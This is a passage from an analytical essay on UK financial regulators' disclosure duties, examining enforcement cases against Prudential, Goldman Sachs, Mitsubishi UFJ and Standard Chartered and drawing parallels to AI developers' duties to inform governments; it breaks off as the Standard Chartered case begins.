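How the bank must notify the FCA depends partly on why it is reporting. It can make a notification solely under Principle 11 orally, but the FCA expects a written one if the matter is complex or may require the FCA to act. Most other notifications must be in writing, usually on a set form, and are invalid if they break these requirements. The bank with a 50% chance of a £240,000 error could therefore begin with a call. With £120 million at risk, it also needs to file the forms, because the matter falls under the rules on immediate notice as well.

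For urgent matters, the FCA tells firms to consider phoning their usual supervisory contact before sending anything in writing. It warns that a voicemail or a message left with someone else is unlikely to be appropriate. A firm should also consider controlling who may notify the FCA on its behalf, since the FCA can treat any notification as authorised. One company in a group may notify for the others, but each regulated firm remains responsible for meeting its own duty to notify.

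A notification must be accurate and complete. The FCA defines completeness using the test in Principle 11, so a notification should include anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told. If the bank reported the fault but left out that an engineer had raised it three months earlier, it would probably fail this test. If the bank can't obtain some of the information, it should tell the FCA that its account is or may be limited.

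The FCA also expects firms to discuss relevant matters with it early, before they make internal or external commitments. The PRA proposed adding the word "timely" to Fundamental Rule 7, but dropped the proposal because the rule already implied prompt disclosure.

A firm must also correct information it has given regulators. Suppose the bank tells both regulators that the chance of a stoppage is 1 in 1,000, and a week later its engineers revise the figure to 1 in 20. The bank must tell them immediately, explain why the first figure was wrong and give the new one.

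## Deciding when to report: Prudential's bid for AIA

A firm may know that it must report a matter but not when. Prudential, one of the UK's largest insurers, faced this question in early 2010 while negotiating to buy AIA, the Asian business of the American insurer AIG. Prudential did not tell the FSA, the FCA's predecessor, until news of the bid had reached the press. Three years later the FSA fined companies in the Prudential group £30 million.

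AIG was selling AIA to repay the money the US government had lent it in the 2008 crisis. It could either float AIA on the stock market or find a buyer. Prudential offered $35.5 billion, including $20 billion in cash, and planned to raise £14.5 billion through a rights issue, in which a company offers new shares to its existing shareholders. This would have been the UK's biggest ever rights issue, almost equal to Prudential's stock market value of £15.2 billion.

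Two parts of the FSA had an interest in the bid. Supervisors oversaw the group through its UK insurer, The Prudential Assurance Company, which had about 7 million customers and was bound by Principle 11. The parent, Prudential plc, was not an authorised firm, but its shares were listed in London, so it had to deal openly and cooperatively with the UK Listing Authority (UKLA), the part of the FSA that enforced the rules for listed companies.

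### Four weeks of postponement

In December 2009 AIG's chief executive asked Tidjane Thiam, chief executive of Prudential and chairman of Prudential Assurance, whether Prudential would like to make an offer for AIA. The FSA later described what followed in three final notices, the published documents in which a UK financial regulator states its findings and the penalty.

According to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2013) to Prudential Assurance, Prudential's directors met on 31 January 2010 and agreed that a leak was the main risk to the deal. They thought the FSA might leak it, and wanted to meet their duty to inform the regulator while minimizing that risk. The next day Credit Suisse, the investment bank advising Prudential on the listing rules, told it to approach the FSA well before signing. Prudential expected at the time to announce the deal on 15 February, so the bank recommended approaching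 the FSA by 3 February. Prudential thought the deal was still too uncertain to do so.

The planned dates then kept moving:

| Date of the plan | Planned date for telling the FSA | Planned announcement | Days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 3 February | 15 February | 12 |
| 3 February | 17 February | 26 February | 9 |
| 8 February | 15 February | 26 February | 11 |
| 26 February | 1 March | 2 March | 1 |
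| What happened | 27 February | 1 March | 2 |

On 11 February Thiam told the board that the US Treasury, which controlled 80% of AIG's shares, had become much more supportive, and that the AIG committee in charge of the sale, previously hostile, had voted to keep talking. But he said progress had been slower than expected. On 12 February Prudential sent AIG a revised proposal that named a price for the first time, $35.5 billion.

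That same day, Thiam and another director attended the annual meeting at which supervisors discussed the group's strategy. The supervisors asked detailed questions about growth in Asia and about plans to raise debt and equity. Thiam talked at length about expanding in Asia, but neither he nor his colleagues mentioned the bid.

By 17 February Prudential had told its largest shareholder about the deal and won its support. The board had also changed its plan for what to do if the news leaked. Instead of abandoning the deal and announcing that it was not in discussions, Prudential would now confirm the talks. It had understood since early February that this change would require it to tell the FSA, but it did not do so.

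Credit Suisse raised the matter again on 18, 22 and 24 February, according to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2013) to the parent company. On the 18th it asked Prudential for permission to consult the UKLA without naming its client, but Prudential never agreed. On the 23rd Prudential planned to approach the FSA the following day, but moved the date to the 26th to coincide with the AIG board's decision. By the evening of the 26th, Prudential knew that a leak was likely but still did not call the FSA. The press reported a rumour of the deal on the morning of Saturday 27 February, and Prudential informed the FSA that afternoon.

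Prudential announced the deal on Monday 1 March. Its shareholders were doubtful, AIG refused to lower the price, and Prudential withdrew on 3 June.

### Why fear of a leak delayed the call

A leak in early February would have ended the bid, because Prudential planned to walk away rather than risk a fall in its share price or a long suspension of trading. Each additional person who knew about the deal made a leak more likely. Telling the FSA early would mostly have benefited the FSA, by giving it more time to examine the deal. A company in this position that weighs only its own interests will tell its regulator as late as it can.

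Prudential did tell others about the planned bid when doing so helped the deal. By 25 February it had consulted its two largest shareholders, who together held more than 16% of its shares, and Thiam had met AIA's chief executive twice. Prudential needed both the shareholders' votes and the FSA's consent, but apparently thought it could seek the consent later.

Prudential Assurance maintained that it had considered the risk of a leak only in deciding whether to approach the regulator earlier than the rules required, and not in judging when it had to. The FSA treated this as support for its view that fear of a leak had influenced the timing. That inference is not quite convincing, since a firm can decline to report early and still intend to meet its deadline. Prudential's conduct after 17 February is better evidence for the FSA's view, because the firm stayed silent for another ten days when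 it had already passed the point at which it believed it had to report.

The FSA called the fear that it would leak "unwarranted", but the notices include no evidence about how well it kept secrets. The leak that did occur is very unlikely to have come from the FSA, since Prudential had not yet told it about the deal. But a firm that believes its regulator leaks will delay reporting, even if the belief is false. An AI developer would have a similar reason to wait before telling a government about an unreleased model or a new way of doing research, particularly if it feared that competitors would find out. Confidentiality rules can reduce this fear only if companies trust them.

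### What the delay cost the FSA

The UKLA had the least time to make its decision. Prudential preferred to buy AIA directly, but AIA was so large that the rules would have classed the purchase as a reverse takeover, in which a listed company buys a business at least as large as itself or one that fundamentally changes it. Regulators often suspend a company's shares when such a deal becomes public, because investors lack the information to value it. Alternatively, a new holding company could acquire both Prudential and AIA, which Prudential thought would probably avoid a suspension.

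Prudential's proposals reached the UKLA in the early hours of Sunday 28 February. Before the market opened on Monday, officials had to decide whether either version of the deal could go ahead without a suspension. A long suspension could have left tens of thousands of investors unable to trade their shares, but trading on too little information could have disrupted the market. Had Prudential told the UKLA on 17 February, officials would have had 12 days to decide and only the holding company option to consider.

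The late notice also left the supervisors short of time. They led the international group of regulators overseeing Prudential, and found it harder to answer overseas regulators' questions when the news broke. They then had to work out whether the enlarged group would have enough capital, and whether it could move surplus capital from one country to cover losses in another. Prudential could not satisfy them by 5 May, when it had planned to publish the prospectus for the rights issue, and published it on 18 May instead.

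The FSA believed that earlier notice would probably have avoided the postponement. Prudential denied any connection. The FSA's claim is plausible, because notice on 11 February would have given supervisors 16 more days. But some of their questions may have depended on AIA's finances, and Prudential itself lacked key figures until late in the talks, so extra days in February might have been less useful than the same number in April.

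The FSA accepted that the delay had no effect on markets and that its officials had made the right decisions in the time available. It fined Prudential £30 million because the delay had created a significant risk that officials would make the wrong ones. The FSA reasoned that a firm cannot know how its regulator will respond to an issue or how long that will take, so it is not for the firm to decide how much time the regulator needs.

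### Prudential's argument for a narrow reading

Prudential Assurance accepted that the FSA would reasonably expect notice of a purchase on this scale, but disputed when that notice was due. Its lawyers argued that the FSA should read Principle 11 narrowly because it is very broad and the FSA can punish firms for breaching it. They relied on two principles of English law. Legal certainty requires that people can work out what the law demands of them before they act. The principle against doubtful penalisation requires that any ambiguity in a rule that carries a punishment be resolved in favour of the accused.

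They argued that a firm could therefore breach Principle 11 only if it could reasonably have predicted at the time that its conduct would be a breach. A duty to report at "the earliest opportunity" failed that test, they said, because no firm could tell when that moment had arrived.

Prudential Assurance next relied on the FSA's own guidance. Under the guidance on changes in who controls a firm, firms should discuss prospective changes at the earliest opportunity and, "as a minimum", before anyone signed a formal agreement. Under the general guidance on Principle 11, firms should raise matters early, before making internal or external commitments. Prudential Assurance claimed that the FSA had set clear minimum standards, and that the duty therefore began only when a firm was about to commit itself. The FSA did not allege that Prudential Assurance had missed that deadline. Prudential Assurance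 added that a firm that follows the guidance cannot be in breach.

Prudential Assurance also had a fallback argument in case the duty could arise before any commitment. It argued that, where no guidance clearly required notice at a particular time, the FSA could expect notice only when it should have been clear to the firm that the regulator needed the information to do its job. On this argument, the FSA had nothing to do until the deal was highly likely, except some useful advance planning. AIG had long preferred to float AIA, so for most of February a sale to Prudential was no more than possible. Prudential Assurance argued that any intelligible test had to consider likelihood, or firms would have to report deals that would almost certainly never happen.

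The parent company, Prudential plc, also argued that the FSA was inventing a disclosure duty that the listing rules did not contain. Listing Principle 6, the rule that applied to it, required only that it be open and cooperative, and lacked Principle 11's words about disclosing what the FSA would reasonably expect to know. Prudential plc also cited a 2004 consultation paper in which the FSA had written that the listing principles would be available against a minority of companies that "deliberately circumvent the rules". The FSA had accepted that Prudential's breach was not deliberate.

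### The FSA's replies

The FSA held that Principle 11 was broad but not ambiguous. Because the test is objective, the FSA gave no weight to Prudential's claim that it had always intended to announce the deal on 9 March rather than 2 March.

The FSA conceded two limits on the duty. A firm is liable only if it was at fault, meaning that it should reasonably have realised it had to disclose. And if guidance provides or suggests that an action does not breach the principle, the FSA cannot fairly treat it as a breach.

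The FSA replied that the passages in its guidance about changes of control and commitments were illustrations. It said the duty arose from the whole transaction, including the change of control, the size of the rights issue and its effects on the group's finances, strategy and risks. The FSA accepted that the guidance set a minimum standard for changes of control, but found it unnecessary to decide whether Prudential Assurance had met that standard.

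This is the weakest part of the FSA's reasoning. The FSA conceded that firms may rely on guidance, so it should have explained why Prudential Assurance could not rely on a stated minimum. It could have pointed out that the guidance called for discussion at the earliest opportunity and gave signing as the latest acceptable point, so a firm could meet the deadline without having raised the matter as early as possible. Other guidance in force at the time also listed business expansions and changes to a firm's capital among the matters to report while they were still proposals.

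The FSA also rejected the parent company's argument. It said that being open must include full and timely disclosure, and that the listing rule needed broad wording because the UKLA does not supervise listed companies day to day. This answer blurs the two limbs of Principle 11, because if openness already requires a company to volunteer important news, the separate duty to disclose adds less than its wording suggests. The FSA read the 2004 paper as describing one use of the listing principles, not as a promise to use them only against deliberate offenders.

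The FSA also pointed to guidance telling companies in doubt to consult the UKLA as early as possible. The advice is sensible, but a company that asks whether it must disclose a deal usually reveals the deal by asking. Credit Suisse's proposal to consult without naming its client would have partly solved this problem.

Prudential also argued that the FSA should apply the criminal standard of proof, given the size and character of the penalties. The FSA instead asked whether a breach was more likely than not. The law firm Milbank thought the FSA gave inadequate reasons for using the lower standard (*FSA Fines Prudential and Publicly Censures Its CEO*, 2013).

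### Was Prudential a good test of uncertainty?

The uncertainty argument has some force in principle. Milbank noted that earlier cases under Principle 11 had tended to involve small retail brokers or advisers who sent the FSA incorrect reports. The FSA accepted that no earlier decision was comparable, so an adviser in February 2010 could not have pointed to a case in which it had fined a large company for reporting a takeover too late. Each published decision gives later firms a clearer idea of what the regulator expects, but under any open-ended duty, some firm will be the first to break it in a new way, without a comparable decision to guide it.

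But Prudential's own records of what it had understood weakened this argument. It had a timetable and its own trigger for telling the FSA, and its adviser repeatedly urged it to approach the FSA early. Prudential replied that its advisers had never described this as a regulatory requirement. The FSA accepted that, but thought it did not justify ignoring the advice.

The FSA chose 11 February as the date for Prudential Assurance and 17 February for its parent. The earlier date is easier to dispute. On the 11th the board heard that progress was slow and cancelled a meeting planned for the 17th, which it later reinstated. A reasonable firm might have waited a few days before reporting. On the 17th the board decided the deal was advanced enough to acknowledge in public if it leaked. The FSA would have had a stronger case on timing, and given up little else, if it had used the later date for both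 companies.

The meeting of 12 February was more damaging to Prudential than either date. Prudential Assurance argued that an already scheduled meeting gave it an opportunity to disclose the bid but did not oblige it to. The FSA treated the failure to mention the bid as a breach of the duty to be open and cooperative. This seems right, because even a firm unsure when to volunteer news should not answer detailed questions about its Asian strategy and capital plans while leaving out a possible $35.5 billion purchase in Asia.

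### Likelihood against impact

Prudential Assurance wanted the duty to begin when a deal became highly likely. The FSA replied that likelihood was one consideration, and that the deal's effects on the financial system and on the group were equally important.

Suppose a deal has a probability *p* of going ahead and, if it does, the extra time from early notice is worth *B* to the regulator and the public. Let *C* be the burden of early notice, including the supervisors' time and any risk of a leak. Early notice is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*B*.

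If the benefit of the extra time (*B*) is twice the downside of giving notice (*C*), notice is worthwhile once the probability passes 50%. If the benefit is twenty times the downside, the threshold falls to 5%. A test that always waits until a deal is highly likely applies the same threshold to a small acquisition and to the biggest rights issue in UK history, so the FSA's approach is better suited to rare events with large effects, even though nobody can measure *B* and *C* precisely.

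The formula also shows why firms and regulators disagree. A firm counts all the harm from a leak but only part of the benefit of a better regulatory decision, so its threshold for reporting will be higher than the regulator's. Even an honest firm, left to its own judgement, will tend to report later than the public interest requires.

In its *Final Notice* (2013) to Thiam, the FSA accepted that a deal may at first be so speculative, or its terms so uncertain, that telling the regulator would serve no purpose. *B* in the formula is then close to zero, because supervisors have nothing to analyse. By 11 February, however, Prudential had given AIG a price range of $30 billion to $34 billion, a financing plan and a proposed structure, and AIG was prepared to consider them. Supervisors could have started working out how much capital was needed and which overseas regulators to involve.

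The FSA's low threshold for reporting could overwhelm supervisors with speculative news if it applied to every deal that large companies consider, since many are never completed. The condition that a notification should serve some purpose partly addresses this problem, but it is less predictable than a threshold based on a fixed probability or a signed agreement would be.

A duty covering AI research would need a similar balance. A developer might doubt that a new training method will work but expect it to change how quickly models improve if it does. Under Prudential's test, the developer could wait until success was highly likely, whereas the FSA's test would require it to consider telling the government earlier, once there was enough detail for officials to use.

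### The censure of Mr Thiam

The FSA publicly censured Thiam for being "knowingly concerned" in Prudential Assurance's breach, but did not fine him or find him unfit for his job. Under its policy, it could act against an individual only if he was personally culpable, meaning he had broken the rules deliberately or fallen below a reasonable standard in the circumstances. The FSA did not claim that he had acted deliberately or recklessly.

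Thiam argued in his defence that the board had decided collectively when to approach the FSA, and that he should not override its decision at the strategy meeting. He had taken advice from reputable experts, none of whom had told him that the rules required earlier notice. He had also regarded the deal as "highly unlikely, completely speculative" until 28 February. He argued that a person in his position should face discipline only for conduct clearly outside the bounds of reasonableness.

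The FSA replied that more than one person can be culpable for the same omission. The board had expected Thiam to lead on the timing, and he acknowledged in an interview that it was for him to judge whether to mention the deal on 12 February. His claim that the deal was completely speculative is also hard to reconcile with his 25 February letter to AIG, which described substantial progress and the support of Prudential's two largest shareholders. People exaggerate in negotiations, so the letter does not prove what he believed, but by then the company had consulted those shareholders and was preparing to sign within days.

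Milbank criticised the FSA's decision to single out Thiam. He had acted throughout with the board's knowledge and authority, and another director had been at the same meeting. Milbank concluded that the notice did not clarify when an individual might face action. The FSA had explained why Thiam was responsible, but had not clearly explained why his colleagues were not.

Tracey McDermott, the FSA's director of enforcement, called the failure to inform the regulator "a serious error of judgement". Prudential's chairman, Paul Manduca, defended Thiam in the company's *Statement re FSA enforcement action* (2013) and said Prudential regretted "with hindsight" not having told the FSA sooner.

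### The fines, and the ruling that never came

The FSA fined Prudential Assurance £16 million and its parent £14 million, about 1.5% and 1% of their respective net profits for 2010. Together the fines came to about 0.2% of the planned rights issue. The FSA's main aim was deterrence, and it would have imposed larger fines had the companies acted recklessly or deliberately. Prudential objected that the FSA was punishing it for an honest mistake to deter deliberate concealment by others. The FSA said it also wanted to deter mistakes like Prudential's, in which a firm considers its duty but lets the fear of leaks distort its judgement.

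Prudential plc, Prudential Assurance and Thiam all referred their cases to the Upper Tribunal, the independent court that hears challenges to the regulator's decisions, but then withdrew the references and settled. No judge ruled on Prudential's arguments, so the notices give only the FSA's reading of Principle 11. The settlement does not show that the FSA was right. Manduca said the board wanted to end the matter and keep a good relationship with its regulators, and a company with a strong legal case might have settled for the same reasons.

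No later court or tribunal seems to have decided whether Principle 11 is certain enough to support a penalty. The closest ruling is *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), about a former chief executive of Barclays who failed to correct inaccurate statements in a letter the bank sent to the FCA. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Upper Tribunal found that he had breached a personal duty on senior managers that uses the same "reasonably expect notice" test. Fountain Court Chambers' *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025) quotes the Tribunal's view that the regulator must be able to rely on openness about such matters.

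The decision shows that the Tribunal will enforce the open-ended test against an individual, which gives the FCA some support against a claim that the wording is too vague to enforce. It gives the FCA very little support on the question that divided Prudential and the FSA, which was when a firm must report an uncertain plan. The Tribunal did not have to decide that question, because Staley had approved statements that it found he knew were inaccurate.

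In *Stephen Grant Forster v The Financial Conduct Authority*, the Tribunal described the rules on regular returns as a core part of the FCA's method of "amplifying Principle 11". That fits the FSA's view that detailed provisions illustrate the principle without replacing it. However, the Tribunal also said that the rules do this by specifying what a firm must disclose, which a firm in Prudential's position could quote to argue that detailed provisions limit the general duty.

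## Passing information to the people who report: Goldman Sachs and Mitsubishi UFJ

Prudential's board knew about its bid for AIA and decided when to tell the FSA. In a large international group, though, the staff who learn something important are often not the staff who deal with the regulator, so a firm can break the duty to disclose without anyone hiding anything. The FSA fined Goldman Sachs International for a failure of this kind in 2010. In 2017 the PRA fined two Mitsubishi UFJ companies in a case that began similarly, although executives there later chose to delay telling the regulator.

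### The investigation that London managers knew about

In late 2006 and early 2007, Goldman's New York firm put together Abacus, an investment whose returns depended on a set of American mortgage securities. Goldman Sachs International, the group's London firm, helped sell it to large investors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later alleged that the marketing documents did not disclose that a hedge fund, Paulson & Co, had helped choose the securities and was betting against them.

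Fabrice Tourre, who had worked on Abacus in New York, moved to the London firm in October 2007. In November 2008 the FSA made him an approved person, cleared to do a regulated job dealing with customers.

When SEC staff plan to recommend legal action, they send the person or company concerned a Wells notice, which offers a chance to respond before the SEC's commissioners decide. The FSA reconstructed the sequence in its final notice of September 2010:

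| Date | What the SEC did | What senior people in London knew |
|---|---|---|
| February to May 2009 | Asked to interview London employees who were approved persons, then took their testimony | Four knew in February that Tourre or a colleague had to testify, but had no details |
| 28 July 2009 | Told the New York firm that staff intended to recommend action over Abacus, then sent a Wells notice | Some heard about this in September |
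| 28–29 September 2009 | Told Tourre that he might face action himself, then sent him a Wells notice | Several knew about Tourre's notice and how serious the allegations were |
| 16 April 2010 | Sued the New York firm and Tourre, without warning the firm | The case became public, and the London firm told the FSA |

None of these managers told the London compliance department, whose job was to decide what the firm had to report. The New York staff handling the case saw it as an American regulator's inquiry into an American product. They expected to talk the SEC out of suing, or to settle on terms too minor to matter. Some knew that the London firm had sold Abacus but did not consider what the investigation meant for that firm. The London managers knew that lawyers were involved and assumed the lawyers would tell whoever needed to know.

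The FSA called that assumption "not unreasonable", but also found that the consequences of Tourre's notice for the London firm should have been obvious to the managers. These findings are hard to reconcile, because a manager who saw an obvious need to tell the FSA would have had good reason to check that someone was doing it. The FSA had a stronger case for blaming the firm, which had no procedures to ensure that the managers' assumption was correct.

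The FSA found that the firm had not deliberately withheld anything, and that its failings had not harmed customers, affected the market or earned it any profit. But the failings meant that Tourre remained an approved person for more than six months without the FSA being able to consider whether he was still suitable. The FSA reduced the fine from £25 million to £17.5 million because the firm settled early. Margaret Cole, the FSA's head of enforcement, blamed "defective systems and controls" (BBC News, *Wall Street giant Goldman Sachs fined £17.5m by FSA*).

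The firm breached Principle 11 only by failing to report Tourre's notice. The FSA never decided whether the firm should also have reported the interviews or the New York firm's own Wells notice. It faulted the firm because the compliance department had no chance to consider them, which breached the principles on care and diligence and on responsible management. The FSA could therefore punish the firm for never considering whether it had to report them, without having to prove that it had a duty to do so.

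### The American rule for the same notice

Goldman's New York firm had to report Tourre's notice under a much more specific rule. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American securities firms, keeps a record on each registered employee, which firms update through Form U4. They have 30 days to do so after learning that an employee has received a Wells notice. According to FINRA's *Goldman Sachs to Pay $650,000 for Failing to Disclose Wells Notices*, the firm updated Tourre's form on 3 May 2010, more than seven months after learning of the notice. FINRA fined it $650,000 for this and for a second employee's unreported notice.

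The cause was the same as in London. Outside lawyers promptly told Goldman about the notices, but nobody told the compliance unit that updated the forms. The firm's written procedures did not mention Wells notices. Corporate Counsel Business Journal reported that FINRA took this omission to suggest that Goldman thought the duty to update arose much later in an investigation. If so, the firm had misread a listed reporting trigger that FINRA had explained in published guidance since 1998.

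A fixed trigger and an open-ended duty therefore both failed on the same event, for related reasons. Goldman had a global registrations team that dealt with both FINRA and the FSA, and a single message to it would probably have prompted both reports. Neither rule could work unless the people who knew about the notice thought to tell that team.

The case does not show that the two kinds of rule work equally well in general, because it concerns one firm and both failures ended only after the SEC had sued. It also does not test how well either rule covers unforeseen events, because Tourre's notice was about as foreseeable in London as in New York. The FSA's guidance on whether people are fit for regulated jobs already mentioned potential proceedings by other regulators, and said that firms should inform the FSA of such matters.

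The American rule was easier to build into a company's routine. Goldman could have told its lawyers to forward every Wells notice to the registrations team the same day, but no such instruction can cover everything the FSA would reasonably expect to know. The open-ended duty could apply earlier, though. Under FINRA's *Form U4 and U5 Interpretive Questions and Answers* (2013), a FINRA investigation is reportable once staff have given a Wells notice, while subpoenas and preliminary inquiries are not. The FSA thought the London firm could have begun considering a report in February 2009, when the SEC asked for interviews, and should have done so by July at the latest.

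The British fine was about $27 million at the exchange rate the BBC used, roughly 40 times the American one. Fortune's *Finra slaps Goldman's wrist in Fab case* (2010) called the American fine a "halfhearted slap", although Corporate Counsel Business Journal described it as unusually large for a late form. The fines are a poor measure of the two rules' merits, because the FSA was also punishing weak controls at a firm that had made $4.8 billion before tax in its latest accounts.

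### Mitsubishi: Tokyo's negotiations and London's silence

Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ is a Japanese bank with a branch in London, so the PRA regulates it directly. In June 2013 the bank paid $250 million to the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's banking regulator, for handling dollar payments in breach of US sanctions. The settlement relied on a review by the accountants PwC of past payments. On 18 August 2014 the DFS published a settlement with PwC in which it concluded that the bank had pressed PwC to remove a warning from its report.

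The bank now thought there was a serious risk that the DFS would take further action against it, and its board discussed the PwC settlement on 27 August. The DFS contacted the bank on 2 September, and by 18 November the bank had agreed to pay a further $315 million. The agreement also restricted the American business of a man whom the PRA calls Mr B in its final notice of February 2017. He had left the bank in 2010, and by 2014 he was chair of MUFG Securities EMEA, the group's London securities firm.

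The bank kept its Japanese regulators and some American ones informed during the negotiations. It told the PRA at 5pm on 18 November, about 48 minutes after the DFS had announced the settlement.

Part of the explanation is how the bank circulated information. Local offices reported problems to Tokyo, which was supposed to pass them on to any other country they affected. This worked only if Tokyo knew what regulators in those countries expected, and the PRA found that it was not sufficiently aware of the British requirements. A senior employee in London said that compliance staff there often learned from the media about investigations into the bank in other countries. On 30 October they told the PRA about a *New York Times* article reporting that the DFS had reopened the 2013 case. They could tell it nothing more, because Tokyo had not told them that negotiations had been under way for seven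 weeks.

The securities firm also had a chance to tell the PRA. One of its directors, Mr A, knew in September that the bank's advisers had interviewed Mr B, and in early October a colleague elsewhere in the group asked him to consider what the DFS case might mean for Mr B. On 21 October the firm met the PRA to discuss plans for the chair's succession but did not mention that the case might affect the current chair.

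The omission resembles Thiam's silence about AIA at Prudential's strategy meeting, but the securities firm knew much less than Prudential did. The DFS did not send its draft settlement until 31 October, and the PRA accepted that the bank had given the securities firm very limited information. Still, the firm did not need to know the outcome to tell the PRA that an overseas investigation might affect its chair.

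Even after the London compliance staff learned of the negotiations, the companies put off notifying the PRA. Tokyo told the staff on 6 November, and they advised that the securities firm should notify the PRA. On 11 November they forwarded legal advice to Tokyo that the bank should approach the DFS so that it could tell the UK regulators. The bank also received separate advice to wait until the settlement was closer to final before approaching the PRA. It never asked the DFS, and after several days of discussion the companies agreed to notify the PRA once the settlement was public.

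The PRA concluded that the bank's breaches were not deliberate. It attributed them to a failure to consider the bank's British duties properly and to resolve the conflicting advice. That conclusion seems generous for the last two weeks, when senior people had discussed telling the PRA and decided to wait, though they may have believed they were allowed to. The PRA did not list a similar finding among the mitigating factors for the securities firm.

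After 30% discounts for settling early, the bank paid £17.85 million and the securities firm £8.925 million. The securities firm's fine was about 3% of its annual revenue, while the bank's was less than 0.1% of its worldwide revenue, even though the bank had largely caused the failure for which the securities firm was fined. The PRA thought revenue was a poor basis for either fine. It also fined two Mitsubishi directors.

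### When another regulator requires secrecy

The bank did have a legal reason for caution. Under section 36.10 of New York's Banking Law (New York State, *Examinations; Right of Inspection; Penalties for Refusing to Permit Examination*, 2019), reports and correspondence from the DFS's examinations and investigations are confidential. According to the PRA, the bank needed the DFS's consent to share this information with any third party, including another regulator, and risked a large fine for sharing it without consent. The bank seems to have regarded these obligations as particularly strict after its dealings with the DFS over the 2013 case.

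The law made it hard even to get advice. On 10 November, Mitsubishi's American lawyers said that the securities firm could consult an adviser about its UK duties, but warned that the DFS might not be pleased and advised the firm to reveal as little as possible. Executives thought that an adviser who knew so little could not give useful advice, so they did not seek any at first. Raice and Nofziger (2017), in *NY Regulator's Untenable Authority Over Confidential Info*, later disputed the DFS's claim that section 36.10 stopped firms from confiding in their own outside lawyers without permission. By March 2024 the rules in the New York Department of Financial Services' *Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* allowed firms to do so on certain written conditions. Firms still need the department's prior written approval to share such information with a foreign regulator.

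The PRA criticised the bank for never asking the DFS for permission to tell the PRA, even though it had asked for and received permission to tell other regulators. The PRA did not say that the bank should have broken New York law. The DFS had been fairly accommodating, letting the bank pass documents to Japan's Financial Services Agency once the bank and the agency had signed letters. When the DFS refused to let the bank share the draft settlement, it still allowed the bank to read parts of it to the agency. The PRA listed the bank's different treatment of regulators first among its reasons for regarding the breach as particularly serious. It also found that the bank had given the settlement priority over notifying the PRA.

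The bank also had time to act before September, when the negotiations began and the secrecy restriction took effect. In late August it already saw a serious risk of further action, and the PwC settlement that had raised the risk was public. According to the PRA, the bank's failure to consider its duty began in this period. The bank could have called its supervisors then without using any confidential information from the DFS.

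A firm caught between two regulators should therefore ask the first, early on, for permission to tell the second. The PRA's notice does not settle what a firm should do if the first regulator refuses. The firm might tell the second regulator only that there is a matter it cannot discuss, which the word "appropriately" in Fundamental Rule 7 may allow. But in a case like Mitsubishi's, where the earlier settlement was public, even that could reveal most of the secret.

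Regulators can ease the conflict by talking to each other. The DFS has signed cooperation agreements with European authorities, including the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021) with the European Central Bank and the *Memorandum of Understanding on Cooperation and Information Exchange* with the European Banking Authority. But even with an agreement, officials may still miss what matters to a colleague abroad, as Goldman's lawyers in New York missed what mattered to the London firm.

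AI developers could face similar conflicts, possibly with the same department, because the RAISE Act's new office is part of the DFS. Section 36.10 is a banking law, so DFS oversight alone would not make it apply to AI developers. But any authority investigating a developer may want the investigation kept secret. If another government imposed an open-ended duty to inform it, the developer would need to know whether that duty gave way to the first authority's demand for secrecy, or at least required the developer to ask that authority for permission to disclose.

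### The procedures that were missing

According to the FSA's notice to Goldman, nobody handling the SEC case had to ask which other companies in the group it might affect, or to raise it with those companies' compliance staff. This would have been easy to check, because the group's registrations system held information on staff and their registrations around the world. The FSA thought the registrations team would probably have spotted Tourre's approval if anyone had told it about the SEC's notice to him.

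The London compliance department also had no good way to find out when others had failed to tell it something. It could, for example, have asked the legal departments for a regular list of open investigations. This kind of check suits an open-ended duty because compliance staff can review the whole list and decide for themselves what the regulator would want to know.

Confidentiality can stop such a check from working. Once the DFS raised the possibility of disciplining individuals, Mitsubishi severely restricted who could discuss the subject. That possibility also made the matter more important to the PRA, which has to judge whether senior people are fit for their jobs. The bank's London policy put its regional compliance team in charge of notifying the PRA, but this could work only if the team had the information. A company that limits sensitive news to those who "need to know" must therefore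 include, from the beginning, the people who report to regulators.

Mitsubishi also lacked a clear way to reach a decision. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) found no clear agreement about who should notify it. Discussions focused on whether the securities firm should report the news about Mr B, and nobody properly considered whether the bank had to report that it faced a second large penalty. The regulator's announcement, *PRA imposes fines on The Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ Limited* (2017), emphasised that senior managers with roles in several companies must consider the duties of each one. When advisers disagree, someone also needs the authority to choose between them promptly.

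Procedures cannot name every subject in advance, so the FSA expects senior managers to recognise matters with regulatory implications and make sure the people who report to the regulator know about them. This is a smaller open-ended duty inside the company, and it is easier to meet than Principle 11 because a manager who is unsure can ask the compliance department without alerting the regulator.

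At an AI developer, the engineers doing the research would probably be the first to notice that models had taken over a stage of it, and few of them would deal with governments. Developers have commercial reasons to keep unreleased work within small teams, so the legal or policy staff might hear about the change late and only in outline. A developer under an open-ended duty would need to give those staff regular access to research teams, because an engineer who sees the change as ordinary technical progress has no reason to report it.

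## Reporting a suspected error before it is confirmed: Standard Chartered

In November 2018, Standard Chartered staff found what looked like a $10 billion error in figures that the bank sent the PRA every day. The bank investigated for four months before telling the PRA, although some of the staff who met the PRA every fortnight already knew about the suspected error. At Goldman and Mitsubishi, by contrast, the news had not reached the staff who dealt with the regulator. The PRA fined Standard Chartered £46.55 million in a final notice dated 17 December 2021.

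### How long the dollars would last

In late 2017 the PRA was worried that dollars might flow out of Standard Chartered, a global bank based in London. According to the PRA's final notice, it asked the bank to hold enough dollars to last 91 days in a severe scenario. In that scenario, the bank could not borrow in most wholesale markets, where banks raise money from other institutions, or exchange other currencies for dollars, so it would have to make its dollar payments from the cash and easily sold dollar assets it already held. The measure, called Gap 2, can be expressed as the number of days until that cash and those assets run out.

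A bank with $50 billion of such assets and net outflows of $1 billion a day would last 50 days. If its returns wrongly included another $10 billion, it would appear to last 60. Real outflows are uneven, so an error of that size might change the figure by a few days or by many weeks.

Standard Chartered reached 91 days by the PRA's deadline of 30 November 2017. The PRA calculated the measure from two returns, which the bank now had to send daily instead of weekly. Treasury staff also went through the latest figures with supervisors at regular meetings. The PRA meant the 91-day expectation as a temporary addition to the ordinary liquidity rules, which the group met with an average surplus of $41.1 billion. An error in the dollar measure therefore hid the risk that supervisors had asked to watch without putting the bank in immediate danger.

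### Five errors in fifteen months

Between March 2018 and May 2019 the bank found five errors in its reporting of the measure. Four of them made its position look stronger than it was.

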